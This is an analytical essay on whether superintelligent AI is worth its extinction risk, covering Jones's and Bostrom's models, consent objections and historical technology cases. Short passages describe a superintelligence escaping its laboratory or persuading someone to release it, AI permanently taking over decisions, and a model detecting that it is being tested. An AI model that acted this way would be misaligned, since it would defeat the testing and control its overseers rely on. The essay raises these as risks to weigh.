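AI could raise the total risk people face and still be worth having. People often accept danger for something they want, as when they ride motorcycles or have heart operations. Whether AI is worth the danger depends on what people get in return. Economists and philosophers have modelled two possible benefits, greater wealth and longer life, and the answer differs greatly between them.

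### How much danger is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones gave a simple version of the problem in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024). A planner who acts for everyone must decide how long to leave AI switched on. While it is on, each person's consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. If she turns it off, the growth and the danger stop, and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

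Running AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Economists estimate the value of life from choices such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. Jones puts a year of life at about six times a year's consumption today, so the planner turns AI on. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so the ratio rises, and the planner turns AI off when it reaches ten.

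How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years the planner leaves AI on | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
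|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

Economists commonly use values of *γ* in this range, so the same model can justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a very small one. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would never turn AI on at any value of *γ*.

Jones also considers a single gamble on AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If *γ* is 1, the planner should accept any risk short of certain death, because welfare grows without limit. The most risk she should accept falls to 14% if *γ* is 2 and 7.7% if it is 3, because welfare has a ceiling at these values. For example, on a scale where life today is worth 6, infinite wealth raises welfare only to 7 when *γ* is 2.

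The switch is the least realistic part of the model. People who fear superintelligence think nobody could turn it off once it became dangerous, but Jones's planner can stop in time unless she is unlucky. The yearly risk also stays the same no matter how much people learn about safety.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Suppose AI cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, so that people lived twice as long. Using the same scale, with *γ* at 2 and no discount for years in the distant future, here is the greatest risk of extinction worth taking for each reward:

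| Reward | Greatest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Infinite wealth | 14% |
| A life twice as long | 50% |
| Both | 57% |

Doubling people's lifespans justifies more than three times as much extinction risk as making them infinitely rich. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but a second eighty years could be as good as the first eighty. Extinction also takes away years of life, so a longer life makes up for the same kind of loss. If people care a little less about later years, the figures fall, but longer life still justifies more risk than wealth does. With a 1% yearly discount and a death rate that falls from 1% to 0.5%, longer life alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, and longer life combined with infinite wealth justifies 36%.

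Jones reaches the same conclusion in his fuller model, where a planner who would accept only a small risk of extinction for growth alone will accept a much larger one if AI also reduces mortality. The optimists' promise of cures therefore matters much more to their case than their promise of abundance.

### Paying for safety, or refusing the technology

In "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025), Jones also uses the value people put on staying alive to estimate how much they should spend to make AI safer. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per capita. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

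This calculation estimates the value of reducing the risk, but not how much more spending would reduce it. Spending another 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion a year, would cost about $900 per person each year. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 11,000. Nobody knows whether it would, since there may not be enough good researchers or ideas to fund. Jones includes this uncertainty in a model and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified across a wide range of assumptions, even if people care only about themselves.

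*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, makes a stronger case for caution. They imagine AI that does every kind of paid work better than people, so that the economy can grow as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. They expect such AI to take over the important decisions permanently, so the planner in their model can't shut it down later. If she can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero, she may prefer not to develop the technology at all.

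They explain that this conclusion holds as long as there is a limit to how good a year can be, which also made Jones's planner cautious. If welfare can rise without limit, enough growth can outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, their planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely.

Ordinary growth strengthens the case for caution. The 14% limit on acceptable extinction risk, in exchange for infinite wealth, assumes that people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. If incomes would have grown by 2% a year without AI, and people discount future welfare by 1% a year, the limit falls to about 5%, because AI only brings forward much of the wealth that people would have had eventually. Longer lives would raise the limit again, since ordinary growth has never produced thousand-year lifespans.

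### The operation in numbers

Bostrom bases his case almost entirely on longer lives. He grants that superintelligence brings “unprecedented risks from AI itself”, but argues that people would not be safe without it either.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It uses five quantities:

- *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once.
- *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
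- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the yearly chance of dying stays constant at *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Without superintelligence, the rest of her life is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀. A successful launch makes it worth *q*₁/*m*₁, but the chance of success is only 1 − *x*. Launching is better for her if

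(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is 73 and half the world's people are older than about 30. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If quality of life didn't change, building superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy as long as the risk of it causing extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

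If superintelligence does not stop ageing but raises remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67%. Even 33% is far more than most people would accept for 20 more years.

The 97% limit would fall only to 77% if a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of producing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing. The limit depends much more on how people value the distant future. With a discount of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, and the limit falls to 44%.

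*x* is the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that the system has the wrong aims. Bostrom thinks people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the highest acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the highest acceptable *x*, perhaps even 100%. But people could survive and have no say in anything, as Kulveit's group fears. The formula can represent a worse life with a lower *q*₁, and 1,400 years at half of today's quality would still count as a large gain. But *q*₁ must be positive, so the formula leaves out any future in which people would rather be dead.

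### When to operate

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, safety work reduces the danger by a steady proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. This is close to Binder's rule for timing, but with individual deaths in place of existential catastrophes, and the change makes an enormous difference. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's rule with Ord's background risk says to wait 31 years, until the danger is 0.9%. Bostrom's model says to wait 8 months and launch at 18.6%. A person's yearly chance of dying in his model is 2.5%, nearly thirty times the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe on Ord's figures.

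Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, as Bostrom's table shows for a danger that starts at 50%. If safety work reduces the danger by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. The best wait is 3.9 years if the reduction is 50% a year, and 9.4 years if it is 10%. If it is only 1%, people should launch immediately, since too many would die while waiting for a small improvement. Alarmingly, they would then be accepting a 50% risk to everyone's life because they have almost no idea how to reduce it.

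The constant death rate of 2.5% a year is also unrealistic. It gives people the right average number of years left but puts too many of their deaths in the near future, because most people have a low chance of dying this year and a high chance when they are old. Among 8.3 billion people, it would mean about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites in his introduction.

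This matters most for short delays. At the world's actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the danger has fallen to 6%, instead of 18.6%. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about ten years rather than eight months, even allowing for the rise in people's death rate as they age. The argument that delay has victims still holds, but the case for launching almost at once depends heavily on this simplification.

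### What moves the date

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. Here are the best delays when safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

| Assumption added | Danger starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
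| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Aversion to risk | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting delays the launch because most of the reward comes centuries from now, while the danger comes immediately. The effect is much larger when safety improves slowly. If the danger starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76. But if life after the launch would be far better than life today, discounting can make the best launch date earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

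The prospect of a better life makes people more willing to launch AI, but only up to a point, because a larger gain also makes it more valuable to improve the chance of getting it. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, they should still wait if the danger is above 34%, even if the life on offer is infinitely good.

In these models, the acceptable risk of extinction is lower if people are risk-averse. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He therefore assumes that each extra year is worth less than the last, so a life ten times as long is only about 5.5 times as good. His figure comes from studies of how people value their health, in which participants did not consider lives of 1,400 years. Someone who thinks one full life provides most of what matters would value the extra centuries far less and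 accept much less risk.

Even with all of these adjustments, the risk at launch remains high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching on the date Bostrom calculates to be best still carries a 21% chance that everyone dies.

### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom's advice to develop the system quickly and pause before releasing it comes from another model, in which the rate of safety progress varies. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists, but then they can test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to be large at first, then shrink as researchers solve the easier problems.

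In one of his scenarios, the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. A danger that starts at 20% would drop to about 14% in less than four months and to 10.5% after another year, but five more years would only bring it down to about 8%. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the danger starts at 20% or 50%, though a danger that starts at 50% would still be about 26% at launch.

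This model also gives a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, the danger starts at 50%, and each year of research before then would reduce it by 10%. If people could have the system now instead, Bostrom's results imply that they should study it for about four years and then launch it, 11 months before it would otherwise have existed. Their research in those years would reduce the danger more because they would be working on the real system.

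But the model assumes the windfall, and it also assumes that the system is harmless until somebody launches it. A superintelligence might escape from the laboratory or persuade someone to let it out before then. The danger would then begin when people built it, and the pause before launch would come too late. This is the weakest point in the case for speed, because the benefit of building the system early depends on being able to wait safely before launching it.

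Bostrom considers the possibility that weaker AI would make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by spreading bioweapons, which would make a long pause less attractive. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a danger of 80% in the same scenario would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

### Letting tests decide

A fixed date is a poor plan if researchers might learn something before it arrives. Bostrom's model with testing starts with complete ignorance, in which a system's chance of killing everyone is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced this danger by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its danger at the time.

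If they could run one such test at the very start, a pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. But the test would be bad at distinguishing a 10% danger from a 20% one, since a system would usually pass in either case.

Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it moves the average launch from 1.5 years into the pause to 3 years and lowers the average danger at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, systems that keep passing the tests can be launched sooner, so the launch comes two years earlier and the danger rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. He counts both as improvements because people are better off on average when the launch date depends on evidence.

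He adds that this works only if those in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results. The tests also have to expose the system's faults, which is harder if the system can detect that it is being tested, as Amodei reported one model sometimes could.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive when it ends. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its head start for extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. He says any lead at present is only a few months, so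 such a pause would be short.

### Whose operation is it?

These models use an average patient, which obscures a sharp conflict of interest between people with high and low risks of dying soon. Suppose safety work reduces the danger of launching by 10% a year. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, such as a frail person in her eighties, waiting another year is worthwhile only if the danger is above 48%. For a healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying this year, the threshold is 0.3%. If the danger is 10%, the older person could rationally prefer to launch now and the younger one to wait.

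Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. He answers the objection that a seventy-year-old has already had a full life by arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study suggesting that very old people still value their time. More than two thirds of the hospital patients in it, all aged 80 or over, would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

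But patients choose their own operations, and nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk from AI. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper contains “not a word about consent”. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority. Surveys can test his guess that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

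An optimist could answer that dying people haven't consented to a delay in AI development either. But the risk of extinction can't be limited to people who accept it, and a dying person's right to risk her own life doesn't extend to risking everyone else's. Majority consent would be much better than a decision by one company, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the minority could die too.

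Haggstrom also says the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom does consider that people care about their families. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents. But these concerns are unequal, because most people expect to bury their parents and would regard burying a child as far worse. Many also want their country, religion or language to outlast them, and counting extra years of life doesn't capture these wishes.

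### Killing most people for the benefit of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of extinction in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. By the first model's standard, a launch that almost everyone would call mass murder could therefore be worthwhile. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of humanity at random but gave the survivors 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years per person, which is more than the 40 years people would have had otherwise.

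A defender could point out that before the victims are chosen, each person has the same prospects as in the original gamble, a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of a very long life. Anyone who would accept the original gamble for selfish reasons should therefore also accept the certain killing of 97% of people. That is true, but it is also a reason to doubt the original gamble. A longer average life doesn't make it permissible to kill people, and a 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse than certainly killing 97%, because humanity survives in the second case.

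The example is a weaker objection to modest versions of the argument. Governments approve vaccines that may kill a few recipients but save many more, and people generally accept this when the risk is tiny, the benefits are widely shared and anyone can refuse. A launch with a 0.1% risk of extinction would at least resemble those cases, although nobody could refuse it.

### Other ways to live longer

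If medicine could cure ageing without superintelligence, most of the reward in these models would disappear. If other research reduced death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the limit of 97% would fall to zero, or to 50% if superintelligence still made life twice as good.

Bostrom examines a fall in death rates of this size at the start of the pause. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the best delay for a danger of 50% rises to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. For a danger of 80%, it rises from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with the lower discount rate. If people merely became confident that a cure was five years away, he thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see it.

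However, he never estimates how likely such a cure is, and his main results assume it won't come. This makes a big difference because he accepts that specialised AI might find one. The comparison should therefore include using such AI to research ageing, as well as launching and waiting.

In his defence, progress against ageing has been slow, and narrow AI tools may not be enough. An 85-year-old also can't wait for a treatment that might arrive in 2060. But younger people, who are far more numerous, lose less from delay because another cure might be found.

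### People who do not exist yet

By contrast, Bostrom's best-known earlier argument, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), puts safety ahead of speed. He argued that so many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies that even a short delay would prevent vast numbers of possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that for someone who counts all possible lives, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

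If humanity could flourish for a billion years, then on the reasoning of 2003, reducing the danger by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years, or one per cent of that time. In one case from the 2026 paper, the danger starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, so waiting one year would reduce it by half a percentage point. On the 2003 reasoning, that reduction would be worth a delay of about five million years. For someone who counts only people alive now, it is too small to justify waiting even one year, so people should launch at once.

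The two papers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The earlier one noted that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to value speed. Haggstrom accepts that Bostrom states the limitation openly, but accuses him of giving himself an excuse, because he can answer critics who call the conclusion reckless by saying he was only exploring one ethical view. Haggstrom thinks an author should answer for his choice of view while companies are racing to build the technology.

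Serious arguments support the person-affecting view. A woman who decides not to have a child does not harm that child, because there is nobody to harm. By the same reasoning, extinction is terrible for the people who die, but the billions who would have come later lose nothing, since they never exist. Many people also find it hard to believe that they have a duty to create as many happy strangers as possible.

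But the view also has strange consequences. If a pill gave everyone alive today 1,400 healthy years but made them all sterile, humanity would eventually end. On the strict person-affecting view, the pill would be almost pure gain, except for people who want children. Most people would probably feel that something of great value was being lost, even if they couldn't say whose loss it was.

Even very little concern for future people changes the result. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives, or about 10¹⁸ years of life if each lasts a century. Giving all 8.3 billion people alive today another 1,400 years would add only about 10¹³ years. If a year of a future person's life counted for even 1/86,000 as much as a year of ours,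 the future would matter as much as everything people alive now could gain.

Someone unsure which view is right might therefore be very cautious, since the possible loss is so much greater if future people count. But a large enough possible loss can outweigh almost any doubt, so by this reasoning even a one-in-a-million chance that the impersonal view is correct could justify letting everyone alive today die of diseases that AI might have cured. Few people would accept that. Most care a great deal about those alive now and have some concern for humanity's survival, but neither of Bostrom's papers offers a way to weigh the two against each other.

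## What the history of technology shows

Bostrom and Jones had to guess many of the numbers in their models. Optimists think history is a better guide. For two centuries people have predicted that new machines or growing populations would ruin the world, and in that time lives have become longer and richer almost everywhere.

### A bet on five metals

In 1980 Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted mass famine, accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Ehrlich and two colleagues worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980. If those quantities cost more in 1990, after correcting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich owed Simon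 $576.07.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (*Luck or Skill?*, 2009) recalculated the outcome of Ehrlich's bet with Simon for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. He would also have won 59% of the 25-year periods. But Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Simon wins five of the century's ten decades by large margins, and the century as a whole.

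These results are compatible. Ten-year periods that start a year apart mostly overlap, so the 98 bets contain only about ten decades' worth of separate evidence. Averaging also overstates the return from buying something with an unstable price. If a metal's price halves in one decade and doubles in the next, it ends where it began, but the average of a 50% loss and a 100% gain is a 25% gain.

Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* reports that the data scientist Hannah Ritchie found the prices of the five metals had changed surprisingly little between 1900 and 2022. Simon expected prices to fall, so this supports him only modestly. It counts much more strongly against Ehrlich's fear of scarcity, because by 2022 the world was mining roughly forty times as much copper a year as in 1900.

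The two men never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich wanted to bet on environmental measures such as temperature and carbon dioxide, while Simon wanted to bet on measures of human welfare. *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog Bet On It, quotes a later check of Simon's measures. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, food supply per person also rose, and Simon would have lost only on skin cancer. Ehrlich would have won on temperature and carbon dioxide. People became better off while doing more damage to the climate, so the dispute is partly about whether that damage will eventually make people worse off.

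Ehrlich said the first bet meant nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. We know the man will die because we understand gravity, and Ehrlich had no equally good theory of metal prices. But he was right that a good record doesn't protect anyone from sudden harm.

### Cures and poisons

Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner had tested a vaccine against it in 1796, but the disease went on killing people in poor countries for another 180 years. It disappeared only after WHO began an intensive campaign in 1967. The campaign had better tools than Jenner's, including a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a two-pronged needle that anyone could quickly learn to use. It also needed government funding and cooperation between the United States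 and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

Synthetic fertiliser is probably the optimists' best example. In 1909 Fritz Haber learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps to feed roughly half the world's people. Traditional wheat grew tall and fell over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser, so the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short varieties that could hold up heavier grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, while Ehrlich was predicting famine there. Germany also used Haber's process to make explosives in the First World War.

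The record of leaded petrol is much worse. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 several refinery workers died from the compound. Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters to persuade them that it was safe, although he had recently had lead poisoning. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the lead had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points.

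Simon's theory, in which people look for substitutes when prices rise, helps to explain why this took a century. Leaded petrol gave drivers a smoother engine, but the harm fell on other people's children, who breathed the lead. That harm didn't raise the price of the petrol, so drivers had no financial reason to stop buying it.

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs didn't catch fire or poison people, but they were stable enough to reach the ozone layer intact, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Sunlight there broke them apart and released chlorine that destroys ozone, which no amount of testing in kitchens would have revealed.

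Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set falling limits on CFC production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A fund later paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and scientists advising its members expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that without controls, two thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

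Invention alone would not have solved the problem, because CFCs were cheap and few companies would have chosen to sell something more expensive. Governments were unlikely to accept a ban without a substitute, since it would have meant giving up most refrigeration. The chemical industry fought restrictions for years and dropped its opposition once it expected to have something else to sell. CFCs were also unusually easy to control by treaty, because a few companies made most of them, scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and having more of them gave no country a military advantage. Governments trying to limit AI have only the first of these three advantages, and they may not have it for long.

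### A disease doctors can already cure

Tuberculosis has been curable since the early 1950s. It still killed 1.13 million people in 2025, according to *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). That is 35% fewer than in 2015, but more than any other single infectious agent kills.

Most of these people did not die for lack of an invention. Some 10.6 million people fell ill with TB in 2025, and health services failed to diagnose or report 2.2 million of them, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). Only 59% of newly diagnosed patients had taken one of the rapid tests that WHO recommends. Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, adds that costs to patients and their families are a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment. Malnutrition, which antibiotics cannot cure, is also one of the main causes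 of the epidemic.

Programmes against the disease had $6.6 billion in 2025, 30% of the $22 billion a year that WHO wants by 2027. If the missing $15.4 billion prevented only half of the deaths, it would cost about $27,000 per death prevented, far less than the $10 million at which American regulators value preventing one death. The world could evidently save many of these people now but has chosen to spend the money on other things.

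Fighting tuberculosis also requires some new inventions. The only licensed vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. A 2025 WHO statement, reproduced in Clinical Services Journal's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges*, reports 18 vaccine candidates in clinical trials, six of them in the final phase. But research on the disease received only $1.2 billion in 2023, against a target of $5 billion, so work on new inventions is underfunded too.

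Optimists can reply that a good enough invention makes delivery easier. One dose of smallpox vaccine gave years of protection, while standard tuberculosis treatment means taking pills for months, so smallpox vaccination was much easier for patients and clinics. India now screens villages for tuberculosis with handheld X-ray machines whose images AI software can read. Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026) reports that the country's campaign screened more than 280 million people between December 2024 and March 2026 and found 3.9 million patients, a third of them without symptoms. The software may well have helped, but the government also had to decide to look for these patients and pay for the search.

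Some diseases require new inventions, while others mainly require wider use of existing ones. Preventing dementia deaths depends on a new treatment, but most child deaths could be prevented with existing methods. Heart disease is somewhere in between. Medicine can't cure it, but cheap pills lower blood pressure, and only about one in five people with high blood pressure have it under control. An AI that was brilliant at research might therefore prevent many deaths from dementia but few among children.

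### Who gets the gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson study a thousand years of new technology and find that the gains often went to a small elite, sometimes for generations. Better mills and ploughs raised harvests in medieval England, but lords and the Church took most of the gain, and peasants lived little better. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made the American South rich after 1793 and led planters to enslave many more people.

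They dispute the belief, which Andreessen shares, that wages rise when workers produce more. They argue that this depends on how much an *extra* worker adds. If ten people in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day, and the owner buys robots that let two people ship the same number, output per worker rises from 100 parcels to 500. But a third worker would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to bid up wages. If the technology had created new tasks for people, as railways did for drivers, clerks and engineers, the owner would have had to compete for workers.

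The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages caught up later because new industries needed more labour, and because workers won the vote, trade unions and factory laws. Other historians dispute how slowly wages grew. A rising population and the wars with Napoleon must also have held wages down.

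Optimists can fairly answer that everyone's descendants eventually became far richer. But that answer fits poorly with the case for building superintelligence quickly for the sake of people alive today. A mill worker born in 1780 was probably dead before wages caught up, and on the person-affecting view, her welfare is what matters, not that of her descendants. Danaher's modest optimism, which relies on people steering technology, fits this history better than the idea that the gains spread by themselves.

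### Alarms about earlier technologies

Andreessen's June 2023 essay relies on the moral-panic argument, which holds that the alarm about AI is probably false because alarms about earlier technologies proved false. The Pessimists Archive, an online collection he recommends, contains old newspaper warnings about bicycles, novels, telephones and the Walkman.

The argument is sensible up to a point. If people panic about every new thing, whether or not it is dangerous, their panic is almost no evidence of danger. But it isn't evidence of safety either, so judging the risk requires evidence about the danger itself. Some of the warnings about AI also come from people who built the technology, whereas few critics of the novel had written one.

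The Archive is also a poor sample of past warnings. Its purpose is to remind people of hysteria about new technology, so its editors look for warnings that seem silly now. They have no reason to include warnings that still seem sensible, such as those about leaded petrol in the 1920s.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite bias. Someone who read only its two volumes, from 2001 and 2013, would think that warnings are nearly always right. They describe dangers that people recognised early and did little about, including leaded petrol and CFCs. *Early Warning*, a notice from the United Nations programme UN-SPIDER, describes the first volume as a history of technologies "subsequently found to be harmful".

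The agency knew about this gap. While preparing the first volume, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they report finding 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Many came from a few books by critics of regulation, including one by Aaron Wildavsky.

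Only four of the 88 cases passed the test. These were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that didn't return. In about a third of the cases, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled.

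This is weaker evidence against the moral-panic argument than it seems, because the test was very strict. To count as a false alarm, a case needed both government action and later evidence that gave at least 67% confidence that there was no harm. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count, because no government restricted the vaccine. Yet the claim was plainly a false alarm, and it frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children. Hansen and Tickner also listed mobile phones as unsettled, but a large review for WHO in 2024 found no link with brain cancer. The four in 88 figure measures how often this particular kind of mistake turned up in critics' own lists, so we can't use it as the rate at which alarms are false.

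The classification of nuclear power is the most doubtful. Hansen and Tickner say that critics who call the fear of it exaggerated define the risk too narrowly, because reactors are expensive and produce dangerous waste, in addition to the risk of accidents. But they only briefly mention the argument that America burned more fossil fuel in place of nuclear power. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. The optimists are right here that a technology's risks should be compared with those of the alternative.

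Responding to a false alarm can also cause deaths. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an army base, the United States set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone, and 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, much as Bostrom suggests building superintelligence and pausing before its launch. Other experts thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

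A fair estimate of how often warnings about technology prove right would need a list of warnings compiled before their outcomes were known, and would have to allow for warnings that people acted on. If countries had stopped using CFCs soon after Molina and Rowland warned about them in 1974, the ozone hole might never have formed, and the Pessimists Archive might now list their warning as a false alarm.

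### What should AI be compared with?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, and then adjust it for what is special about the case in front of them. This works well when it is obvious which cases are similar. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several comparisons for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outdoes people at most mental tasks. These are his results for a period of fifty years:

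| Comparison | What he estimates | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that might have looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that they kill everyone | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
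| Other supposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff combines the evidence in different ways and estimates the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 0.01% and about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

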